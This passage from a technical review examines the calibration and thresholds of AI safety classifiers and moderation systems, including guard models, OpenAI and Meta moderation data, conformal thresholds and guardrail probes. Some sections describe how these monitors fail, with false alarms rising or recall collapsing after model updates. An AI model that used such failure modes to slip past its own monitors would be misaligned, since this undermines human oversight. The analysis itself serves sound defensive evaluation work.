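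Recalibration can't separate items with identical scores. Suppose a guard gives 10% of benign items and most harmful ones a score of exactly 1. An operator who wants a false-positive rate of 1% would have to block one in ten of these items at random, and would catch only a tenth of the harmful items that blocking them all would catch. Na reports a loss of about this size for GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which kept around 10% of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Reasoning's Razor* had reported a smaller loss of the same kind in its fine-tuned safety classifier.

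Averaging the guard's verdicts over several runs would add few intermediate scores. When Na had the guard reason again about the same items, only 2.5% of text verdicts and 7.8% of image verdicts changed.

Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, produces a score without written reasoning. Its ECE was 0.043, and a single temperature lowered it to 0.015. A guard that is well calibrated on complete responses can still raise many false alarms in use. When Na had ResponseGuard check responses after every sentence and stop them once the score reached 0.5, it interrupted 95% of harmful responses but also 28.5% of benign ones. Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the guard would stop a benign ten-sentence response 26% of the time.

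*Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that three earlier language models also gave extreme confidence scores when judging implicit hate speech. Each model's scores fell in a narrow range, which tended to be high for GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-7b and low for Mixtral-8x7b. Calibration therefore depended largely on how often each model was right.

### Natural traffic

Nearly all the benchmarks above contain a far higher proportion of harmful content than live traffic does. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) comes closer to real conditions, using 142,658 public comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Several people rated each comment, and the dataset records the fraction who called it toxic. Most of the comments come from a sample chosen to include many that raters disagreed on, but 24,965 come from a random sample of natural traffic.

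The audited classifier is an anonymized commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav measured its calibration against the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic. On natural traffic, its ECE was 0.33. On average, only 49% of raters considered a comment toxic when the model scored it 0.97. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE to 0.13, which is still about as large as the error of the best guards in the first audit.

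The calibration error of 0.13 that remained after isotonic regression suggests that Yadav's fitting data differed from the test data. Isotonic regression estimates the average rating at each score directly, so with thousands of comments from the same traffic it should leave almost no calibration error, provided that comments with higher scores are on average more toxic. The data would differ if Yadav fitted the correction on the whole collection, with its many contested comments, and then measured the error on the natural sample. This explanation seems more likely than Yadav's conclusion that an order-preserving correction can fix only part of the problem.

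The study also shows that an operator that recalibrates may have to change its rule for human review. Yadav assumed that leaving up a toxic comment is five times as bad as removing a harmless one, which puts the best threshold at 1/6, or about 0.17. The table gives the average loss over all possible amounts of human review.

| Comments that go to review first | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Raw score closest to 0.5 | 0.504 |
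| Recalibrated score closest to 0.17 | 0.504 |
| Random choice | 0.546 |
| Recalibrated score closest to 0.5 | 0.554 |

Reviewing raw scores near 0.5 worked well only because a raw score of 0.5 happened to correspond to a recalibrated score of 0.24, close to the threshold of 0.17. Operators who recalibrated the scores but kept reviewing those near 0.5 would do slightly worse than if they chose at random. They should instead review scores near their own threshold.

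Yadav also ran five open guard models on a balanced subset of 435 comments. IBM's Granite Guardian had the lowest ECE, 0.123, but an AUC of 0.59, where 0.50 is chance. The smaller ShieldGemma model had about twice the ECE, 0.242, and an AUC of 0.83. An operator with labelled data would do better with ShieldGemma, because recalibration can correct its scores but cannot make Granite Guardian better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

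### The missing test by category

None of these audits tests per-class recalibration, the correction that a moderation operator would most like to know about. Liu and colleagues, Hu, and Na recalibrated a single safe-or-unsafe score, and Yadav recalibrated a single toxicity score. A guard model could be well calibrated on either score and still be overconfident about threats and underconfident about self-harm.

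Yadav had most of the data needed for a direct test. The commercial model also scored each comment separately for threats, insults, identity attacks, obscenity, sexual content and severe toxicity, and the dataset includes raters' judgements on all six. But Yadav reports recalibration only for overall toxicity. The rarest harms would still have too few positives to test, since a category with a base rate of 0.017% would have about four in the natural sample.

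da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built small guards with separate scores for seven categories. They wrote software to tune a threshold for each category but left it switched off and used 0.5 throughout. Their development data contained no harmless prompts, so tuning would have lowered the thresholds to catch more harm without registering the extra false alarms.

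Their results by category show large differences that a safe-or-unsafe verdict can hide. Llama Guard 3, which they used to label the training data, had an F1 of 0.78 for physical harm, 0.68 for self-harm and only 0.38 for nonviolent crime. These scores come from a test set with 76 to 300 prompts per category and no harmless prompts, so they don't show how precise the guard would be on live traffic.

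da Cruz Filho and colleagues also gave rare categories more weight in training. When they removed the weights from one small model, its F1 for self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20, and its false-positive rate on harmless prompts fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. They consider the weights the decisive part of their method. But removing weights lowers a rare category's scores, and the threshold stayed at 0.5. Lower thresholds might have recovered much of the loss, so the experiment doesn't show that the weights made the model better at recognizing self-harm.

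Other researchers have fitted separate corrections for related purposes. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) describes a method for steering a language model away from harmful answers, not for blocking text. For each harm category, the method measures how close the model's internal state is to typical unsafe examples and rescales this measure on held-out examples. The rescaled score runs from 0 to 1 but is not a probability. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a small set of labels to fit a separate correction for each cluster of similar inputs. Many clusters contained no unsafe items, a shortage that a rare harm category would also face.

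Hospital records offer some evidence on self-harm. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) tests a classifier that finds self-harm cases in the short notes nurses write when patients arrive. The researchers compared an isotonic correction from one hospital with corrections fitted separately at each site. The separate corrections brought the scores closer to the observed frequencies at every site, which again favours fitting on local data. Some of the remaining false alarms came from differences in definition. The reference labels excluded suicidal thoughts without an act of self-harm and sometimes counted an overdose with suicidal intent as negative. A moderation operator whose policy covers suicidal threats would need its own labels, even if its traffic looked exactly like the hospital's notes.

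## Deployed moderation systems and their per-category thresholds

Companies that run moderation systems publish a fair amount about how they find content in rare harmful categories, but very little about how they set thresholds for those categories. Some developers fit a separate threshold for each category, but none appears to have published a test of how much this improves decisions in any one category. Their practice therefore shows only that they consider separate thresholds worthwhile.

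### How OpenAI found rare prompts

Markov and colleagues describe an early version of OpenAI's moderation system, which scored eight categories rather than today's 13. Only 0.04% of prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% threatening hate, so labelling random prompts would have produced almost no training examples of either. For categories such as self-harm, OpenAI began with artificial examples written by GPT-3. It then used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next.

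Each round started with a large random sample of real traffic, which the current classifier scored. OpenAI then selected prompts for labelling in three streams:

- random prompts, so that part of the data would still resemble real traffic
- prompts drawn at random from those that scored above a threshold in some category
- prompts with a score closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

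The researchers compared the method with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the researchers scored 500,000 samples of traffic and labelled about 2,000 of them. The table shows each category's share of the labelled data.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
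| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

About 40% of the prompts chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The method clearly works, but the ratio of 22 for threatening hate is very uncertain. If the percentages cover all three rounds, the 0.67% from active learning is about 40 prompts and the 0.03% from random sampling is about two. With two positives in 6,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the random share runs from about 0.004% to 0.12%, so the true ratio could be as low as 6 or well above 100. Chance may also explain why the random shares in this experiment are about twice the 0.04% and 0.017% that the paper gives elsewhere.

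Active learning probably left most of the threatening hate unlabelled. At a base rate of 0.017%, the 1.5 million scored samples would contain about 255 cases, but the annotators saw about 40. They could see a case that the classifier scored low for threatening hate only if it came through the random stream or scored high in another category.

Markov and colleagues report that active learning improved performance on rare categories by up to ten times, measured by AUPRC on about 5,500 samples of real traffic. A random set of that size would contain about one case of threatening hate and two of self-harm. Either the researchers enriched this set too, or the results for the rarest categories are based on almost no cases.

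The case for collecting real traffic is stronger. A classifier trained on 90,000 public examples had an AUPRC of only 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised it to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. Recalibration that preserves the order of scores could not have produced this improvement.

OpenAI also audited the labels in each category by rechecking ten samples that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier scored above 0.5. This avoids an audit made up almost entirely of harmless text, but ten samples give only a rough estimate. If nine of the ten labels are right, the 95% interval for the true share of correct labels runs from 56% to nearly 100%. The audit also misses harmful prompts that the annotators labelled safe and the classifier scored below 0.5.

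### Why these labels cannot calibrate scores directly

Labels from active learning are poorly suited to recalibration, even when an operator has thousands of them. The classifier has already trained on these prompts, so its scores for them are likely to be more accurate than its scores for new ones. Even if the operator holds some of the prompts out of training, harmful prompts are too common among them because the previous classifier helped select them.

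Suppose a new classifier gives 1,100 live prompts a threat score of 0.3. The old classifier had scored 100 of them high and the rest low, and active learning selected all of the first group but only 1% of the second:

| Old classifier's score | Prompts | Threats | Prompts labelled | Threats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Low | 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

In live traffic, 22 of the 1,100 prompts (2%) are threats, compared with 20 of the 110 labelled prompts (18%). A correction fitted to these labels would therefore turn a score of 0.3 into 0.18 instead of 0.02. An operator with a threshold of 0.1 would block all 1,100 prompts when it should allow them.

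Inverse-probability weights would lower the estimate to 1.8%, but to use them the operator must know each sample's probability of selection. Those probabilities are complicated to work out for OpenAI's procedure, because OpenAI changed the mix of the three streams over time and weighted each metadata group in proportion to the square root of its size. A group with 100 times as many samples would therefore get only ten times the weight.

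The base-rate formula of Saerens and colleagues corrects only for changes in class proportions, so it isn't safe to use on data selected by active learning. Active learning also favours harmful prompts that received high or uncertain scores from the old classifier, which leaves harmful prompts with very low scores underrepresented.

The random stream avoids these problems because it matches live traffic, at least before the adjustment by metadata, but it is too small. A random sample of 2,000 prompts has only a 29% chance of containing a case of threatening hate.

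Markov and colleagues don't explain how OpenAI sets the thresholds behind its yes-or-no flags.

### Shares of users and shares of messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives more recent base rates for three kinds of mental health risk, estimated as shares of weekly ChatGPT users and of messages.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
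|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Even with identical definitions, the share of users would normally be higher than the share of messages, because one message is enough for a user to count. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each, and two of them send ten each about suicide. That is 0.2% of users but 0.02% of messages.

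To estimate precision, an operator whose filter scores single messages needs to know what share of messages are relevant. If that share is 0.05%, the earlier example filter, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would flag 450 relevant messages and about 1,000 others per million, for a precision of 31%. If the operator used the share of users by mistake, it would expect a precision of 57%.

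The 0.05% is close to the 0.04% that Markov and colleagues reported for self-harm, but this is not evidence that the base rate has stayed the same. The older figure is for text that graphically describes or supports self-harm, which would include a story or a request for instructions, while the newer one is for signs that the user may be suicidal.

OpenAI warns that its newer estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events. It also acknowledges the problem of false alarms, comparing its detection system to a test for a rare disease.

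Base rates per message also leave out risks that appear only in context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that seem ordinary on their own but become worrying after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a different conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about such signs so that ChatGPT can use them later. A classifier that receives only the latest message lacks this information. Lowering its threshold might catch a few more of these requests, but it would also flag identical requests from people who are not at risk.

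### What the documentation reveals about thresholds

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the current guide to its free moderation service, includes the full results for a frame from a war film. The frame is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. If each flag comes from a threshold on the category's score, the threshold is at most 0.86 for violence and above 0.38 for graphic violence. Both categories could therefore use the same threshold, such as 0.5, or quite different ones.

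OpenAI doesn't list the thresholds, but a developer could narrow them down by submitting many texts and noting the scores at which the flag changes. The developer would still need labelled traffic to measure the operating points, meaning how much harmful content each threshold catches and how many harmless messages it wrongly flags. These figures would differ between a children's homework service and a crime-writing tool.

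Seven of the 13 categories, including threatening harassment, threatening hate and sexual content involving minors, cover text only. According to the guide, they score 0 when a developer submits an image without text, so a zero doesn't mean that the image is safe. No threshold above zero on these categories can catch a harmful image, so the developer needs another tool for that. In the guide's own example, however, the film frame has a threatening harassment score of 0.0022 rather than 0.

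Developers can also get scores for both a user's message and the chatbot's answer. OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so the two may need different thresholds. If a chatbot answers most messages about self-harm with sympathy and a helpline number, its answers could score high for self-harm even though very few are harmful. The same score would then mean a lower risk in an answer than in a user's message.

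OpenAI warns that custom policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time", which is hard to do for a rare category. At the base rate in Markov and colleagues' sample, a service with 100,000 messages a month would receive about 17 cases of threatening hate, and would have to find them before recalibrating. The developer can reuse its old labels by running the same messages through the new model. But if it chose those messages by their old scores, it also needs to have recorded each message's probability of selection, for the reason given in the previous example.

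Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes a service that scores text for harmful categories, such as insults and violence, and for sensitive topics, such as health and politics. Google tells developers to test thresholds for their own needs, but adds that they "shouldn't depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". OpenAI, by contrast, promised calibrated scores when it launched its current moderation model. Neither company's guide gives calibration figures for any category, so developers can't tell from the guides which company's scores better match real frequencies.

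Google also warns developers not to confuse probability with severity. In its example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher violence score than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence. A single threshold for violence could therefore block the milder sentence and allow the more serious one. Under the cost rule, severe violence should have a lower threshold, but the operator can set one only if the classifier scores severe violence separately, as OpenAI's does for graphic violence.

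### Separate thresholds and sensitivity settings in open guards

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes two open guard models from Astroware AI with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, is the clearest example of thresholds by category. The guard assigns a prompt one or more of 75 labels, each combining a safe-or-unsafe verdict with a type of content. After training, the developers fitted a threshold for each label on held-out data, aiming to catch as much harmful content as possible in high-risk categories and to be more careful about false alarms in categories where many requests are legitimate.

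The guard's developers don't publish its thresholds or its results by category, and they don't compare separate thresholds for each category with a single threshold. The guard's good average results therefore can't show whether the separate thresholds helped. Its smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9% across seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best competing guard, but the two also had different training data. The weights are public, so outside researchers could compare the thresholds themselves.

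Astroware avoided the shortage of examples by generating most of its data with language models. Its evaluation set has 21,710 prompts, an average of about 290 per label, which would be ample for setting a threshold. But about 35% of the whole dataset is harmful, far more than in live traffic. Thresholds that balance false alarms and misses on such data will usually be too low for a rare category, unless the developers corrected for the difference or chose to accept the extra false alarms.

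On the benchmarks, the smaller model had a false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. If 3.4% of traffic were harmful, as in OpenAI's random sample, these rates would give a precision of 43% for all harms together. Live traffic probably contains more easy harmless prompts than the benchmarks, which would raise the precision. Precision for a single rare label could still be much lower, and calculating it would require that label's own false-positive rate.

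The way the guard produces labels may also limit what separate thresholds can do. It generates labels as text and derives a confidence score from the probability of the generated words. If it scores only those labels, a threshold can only remove labels the guard has already generated. A low threshold for threats would then have no effect on a threat that the guard labelled only as harassment.

Differences between languages may matter more than differences between categories. On a benchmark of translated and original prompts, the smaller model's false-positive rate was 16% for European languages and Hebrew, 22% for English, 63% for Southeast Asian languages and 69% for Indian ones. Per-label thresholds do not correct this, because each label has the same threshold in every language. Setting thresholds by both language and category would leave even fewer examples of a rare harm for each threshold.

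The results also depend heavily on the evaluator's definition of harm. The developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors and decided the benchmark's label was wrong in 51% of them. By their count, the smaller model missed 3.1% of harmful prompts instead of 9.5%. They judged the labels by their own policy and reviewed only cases where the guard disagreed with the benchmark, so the lower figure is probably too favourable. For the larger model, one table gives a false-positive rate of 4.7% with 7.7% missed, and another gives 3.5% with 9.6% missed. A higher threshold in the second table would produce this kind of difference, but the developers don't explain it.

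*OpenGuardrails* is simpler, with one sensitivity setting for all harms. An operator can choose any threshold between 0 and 1, or one of three presets at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The text defines high sensitivity as acting on weaker signs of harm, which requires a low threshold. The formulas, however, assign "high" to 0.7, the preset that blocks least, so an operator should check the number before relying on the name.

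The presets cover a narrow range. Several guards in the audit by Liu and colleagues assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts, so moving their thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 would change few decisions. The threshold of 0.01 for a harm 99 times as bad as a false alarm is far below the lowest preset.

Operators of OpenGuardrails can also switch categories on or off for each request. They could set a separate threshold for each category by running the model once per category, as with Llama Guard. The developers report only F1 on whole benchmarks and don't test this approach or the effect of different settings, so they don't measure the benefit by category either.

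### Meta's decision to require more confidence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2025 that the company's filters would require much higher confidence before removing content. Automatic scanning would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would wait for user reports before acting on less severe ones. He called the change a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

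If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.9 implies, under the cost rule, that a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss. Meta has not published its thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far it moved them or whether the change was the same in every category.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by raising thresholds, switching off some error-prone systems and giving others more information. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the initial 50% reduction.

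A fall in the number of mistaken removals is hard to interpret without the number of correct ones. Suppose a filter makes 100 removals, 14 of them wrong, and the operator halves the mistakes to seven by raising the threshold. If correct removals fall from 86 to 80, precision rises from 86% to 92% and the filter still catches almost as much harmful content. If they fall to 40, precision drops slightly, to 85%, and the filter catches less than half as much harmful content as before.

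Meta's prevalence figures, which estimate how much of what people view breaks the rules, give some idea of the downside. The table shows these figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook, with the reasons Meta gave for each change.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | Partly its efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers work |
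| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, and Meta attributes part of the first increase to its efforts to avoid mistakes. But the figures cannot show how much higher thresholds contributed, because Meta also changed its policies and several detection systems in the same period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the later increase largely to reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers label the samples used to estimate prevalence. Some of the measured increase may therefore not be a real increase in prevalence.

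The fall in late 2025 is clearer evidence that detection settings matter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes it to changes to the technology that finds harmful content before anyone reports it. Meta doesn't say whether these changes included lower thresholds, or how many extra mistakes they caused.

Meta's prevalence figures measure how often people view harmful content that remains after Meta's removals, so they are unsuitable as base rates for another operator's filter, which needs the share of posts that are harmful before filtering. If a filter removes 90% of a category and the remainder makes up 0.1% of posts, the category made up about 1% of posts before filtering.

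### Error rates by category

Meta began publishing global precision figures in 2025. In the third quarter, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram for mid-2026.

Meta produces these figures by having people label samples of removed content. According to Meta's *Precision*, two people may check an item, with a third deciding if they disagree, and the measure covers most removals. The measure includes both human reviewers' decisions and automatic ones, so it is not the precision of any classifier at a particular threshold.

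An average of 91% could also hide serious problems in a rare category. If a category accounted for 1% of removals and only 20% of its removals were correct, the average would still be 91% as long as the other categories averaged 91.7%.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains how the company estimates the number of wrongful removals. Meta removes hundreds of millions of spam posts on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so it measures precision separately for each category. Suppose it removed 200 million posts for spam with 98% precision and 5 million for violence and incitement with 70% precision. Combined precision would be 97.3%, and applying it to the second category would give an estimate of about 134,000 wrongful removals when the true number was 1.5 million.

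When a category has too few samples for a reliable estimate, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group. Like sharing a correction between categories, this compromise risks bias. Meta does not publish the precision of each category or say which categories use a broader group's figure.

Precision also doesn't measure how much harmful content a filter misses. To check whether a company has set a category's threshold well, an outsider would need the filter's recall and false-positive rate at that threshold, and the category's base rate in the same traffic. OpenAI publishes some base rates and an AUPRC for each category, but no recall or false-positive rate for its flags. Meta publishes overall precision, but neither recall nor thresholds.

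Recall takes the most work to measure of these figures. Wei and colleagues recommend sampling by score group for reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. This would reduce that work, but it requires scores for content that stayed up, which only the platform has.

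## Tests of fixed thresholds on new traffic and updated models

Even a well-chosen threshold can produce more errors once users change what they write or a developer updates the model. In one test from 2026, a model update raised a filter's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Resetting the threshold on benign examples brought the rate back to its target. Resetting requires no harmful examples, so for a rare category it is more practical than recalibration. But it can't restore recall if harmful content starts to score like benign content.

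### Setting the threshold directly

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared recalibration with a rule that sets the threshold straight from benign scores. The rule is a form of conformal prediction. It takes the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ held-out benign items and converts a new item's score $s(x)$ into a p-value:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The filter flags an item if its p-value $p(x)$ is at most the target false-positive rate $\alpha$. With 2,000 benign items and a target of 1%, it flags an item only if at most 19 of them score as high or higher. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a benign item, not the probability that the item is harmful.

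The rule works because a new benign item from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of ranking in the top 20 of 2,001 is at most 1%. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average over possible samples. According to the order-statistic rule of Tong and colleagues, a threshold set this way has about a 47% chance of an actual false-positive rate above 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the operator would have to lower the limit from 19 benign items to 12.

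Bista and colleagues tested the rule on 7,991 emails, about half of them phishing or spam. BERT, a small language model, had been trained for the task on other emails, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were asked to state a probability. For comparison, they also chose thresholds on a separate validation set, using raw scores, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. The target was a false-positive rate of 1%.

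| Classifier | Method | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Raw scores or temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT | P-value | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude | Raw scores or either correction | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude | P-value | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Raw scores or either correction | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | P-value | 0.1% | 56.4% |

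For Claude, the p-value rule cut the false-positive rate from 0.040 to 0.008 but lowered recall by 6.3 points. The two corrections brought no improvement. Claude's scores took only 11 distinct values, so few thresholds were possible, and recalibration cannot add more.

The comparison probably makes the p-value rule look better than it is. If the validation emails resembled the test emails, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 4% would have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate ones, when the target allowed 17. Most likely, the cutoff for the top 1% fell inside a large group of emails with the same score. The other methods would then have flagged the whole group, while the p-value rule left it out. A raw threshold one step higher would have done equally well. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that an operator with hindsight could choose a raw threshold that gives the same decisions.

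GPT-4o's recall fell sharply for the same reason. Its ten scores allowed a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1.5% or one with 0.1%, but none in between, so the rule had to take the stricter one. Bista and colleagues would reject this classifier for a 1% target. They then let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three per email. Averaging raised the number of different scores from 33 with a single random answer to 105, and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, with the false-positive rate at about 0.5% in both cases. Guard models that reason before answering, and so give nearly every item a score of 0 or 1, would also need finer scores before any threshold rule could help.

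A target false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 benign examples, though Bista and colleagues recommend 1,000 because results varied widely with 100. An operator with 13 categories can use the same benign prompts to set all 13 thresholds, including the one for the rarest category. However, if each category flags 1% of benign prompts, the 13 together could flag as many as 13%.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a scale on which a score of 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Operators who use such a scale can no longer read scores as probabilities. Developers refit the scale on benign items at each release, so their customers can keep the same thresholds. In a test on credit-card fraud, the false-positive rate at 0.5 was 0.1005% on new data. The test covered only one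 model, so it does not show whether the scale stays accurate over a series of releases.

On such a scale, equal scores in two categories can mean very different risks. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision is 12% for a category with a base rate of 0.017% and 89% for one with a base rate of 1%. Ranking prompts from both categories in one review queue therefore still requires a separate probability correction for each category.

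Low false-positive rates also take many benign examples to measure. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a fraction $r$ of its value, Berlin calculates that developers need about

$$n\approx\frac{4}{r^2p}$$

benign items. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter takes 64,000. The 2,995 benign prompts in the earlier calculation are enough to keep the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the resulting threshold may be much stricter than necessary.

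### After a model update

Some filters are probes, small classifiers that take the internal activations of the language model they protect as input. Updating the language model changes the probe's input even if the probe stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then swapped the language model for another version and kept everything else the same. They tested 16 updates of public models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests.

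The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the original. The AUC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911, but recall doubled from 39.6% to 79.1%, so the filter became far stricter even though its threshold stayed the same.

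A later Mistral update had the opposite effect. Recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and the false-positive rate dropped by about 95%. The AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so an operator who checked nothing else would have missed both changes.

Large changes are probably less common in practice than in this study. Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of nine tests, most of which replaced a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions with one that had. Few operators would make that replacement while a filter was in use. The nine updates in the second group are more like those operators would face, and six of them changed the rate by less than a factor of two. Four late training steps changed it by at most 22%. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they can't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

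Most of the changes fit a simple model in which an update shifts and stretches the scores. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those after it. The two-moment model moves each old score $f$ to

$$\tilde f=\mu_1+(f-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

Suppose the raw scores of benign prompts, on the logit scale, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of these prompts. If a model update changes each score $f$ to $0.5+1.2f$, the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. Benign prompts that previously scored at least 1.52 now reach the threshold, so the false-positive rate rises to 6.4%. The increase in the mean alone would have raised it to 3.4%.

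If harmful scores move in the same way, the ranking stays the same. For harmful prompts with an old mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, recall at the old threshold would rise from 75% to 93%. Moving the threshold to 3.29 restores the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% recall. For this kind of change, per-class recalibration has the same effect as resetting the threshold. Here, the operator could use a Platt correction with a slope of 0.83 and a shift of −0.42, fitted from benign scores alone.

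Shire and Kim registered their predictions about the model before scoring the second group of updates. In 57 of 63 tests, across nine updates and several layers of each network, the model matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. A version that only shifted the scores, without stretching them, did so in 46. In the 22 tests where the rate changed most, the full model matched 17 and the shift-only version matched nine. The model uses the mean and spread of the same prompts' scores after the update, so it explains a change after the fact and doesn't forecast it.

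To reset a threshold, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and again set the cutoff at the top 1% of scores. In the first group of tests, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is less exact because it depends on about ten high-scoring prompts, so the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

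Resets did not always restore recall. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the reset left recall at 35.1% on one dataset, down from 39.6% before the update, and at 62.6% on the other, down from 71.3%. The published resets don't include the update that halved recall.

Resetting a threshold limits false positives only on the kinds of benign prompt that the operator has stored. After an update of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the filter's false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by 17%, but the number of XSTest's safe prompts it flagged, which resemble harmful ones, more than doubled. Resetting the threshold on the ordinary prompts would have corrected little of that second increase.

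The same stored prompts can be used to check whether the threshold needs to be reset. Shire and Kim counted how many scored at or above the old threshold before and after each update. Across 156 tests on different layers, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly raised no alarm in 89% of the others. A check based on the AUC detected only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. Developers who use OpenAI's moderation service could run the same count for every category when the model changes.

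### Three kinds of change in traffic

Traffic can change even when the model doesn't. The earlier filter had 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, in a category with a base rate of 0.017%. The table shows how three changes would affect its results on one million prompts if the threshold stayed fixed.

| Change | Harmful prompts | Caught | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
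|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 153 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Base rate falls by two thirds | 57 | 51 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Benign prompts score higher | 170 | 153 | 3,000 | 90% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Harmful prompts score lower | 170 | 51 | 1,000 | 30% | 0.1% | 5% |

Precision falls to 5% in every case, but the remedies differ. If the base rate has fallen, the scores overstate the risk, and the base-rate formula can correct them with one shift for the category. If benign prompts score higher, the operator can raise the threshold, which reduces recall somewhat. If harmful prompts score lower, the filter needs a lower threshold or better training.

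An operator that labels only flagged prompts can't tell a fall in the base rate from a fall in recall, since both leave 51 hits and 1,000 false alarms. A correction fitted to those labels would lower the category's scores in both cases. If recall had fallen, the lower scores would let even more harmful prompts past a fixed probability threshold.

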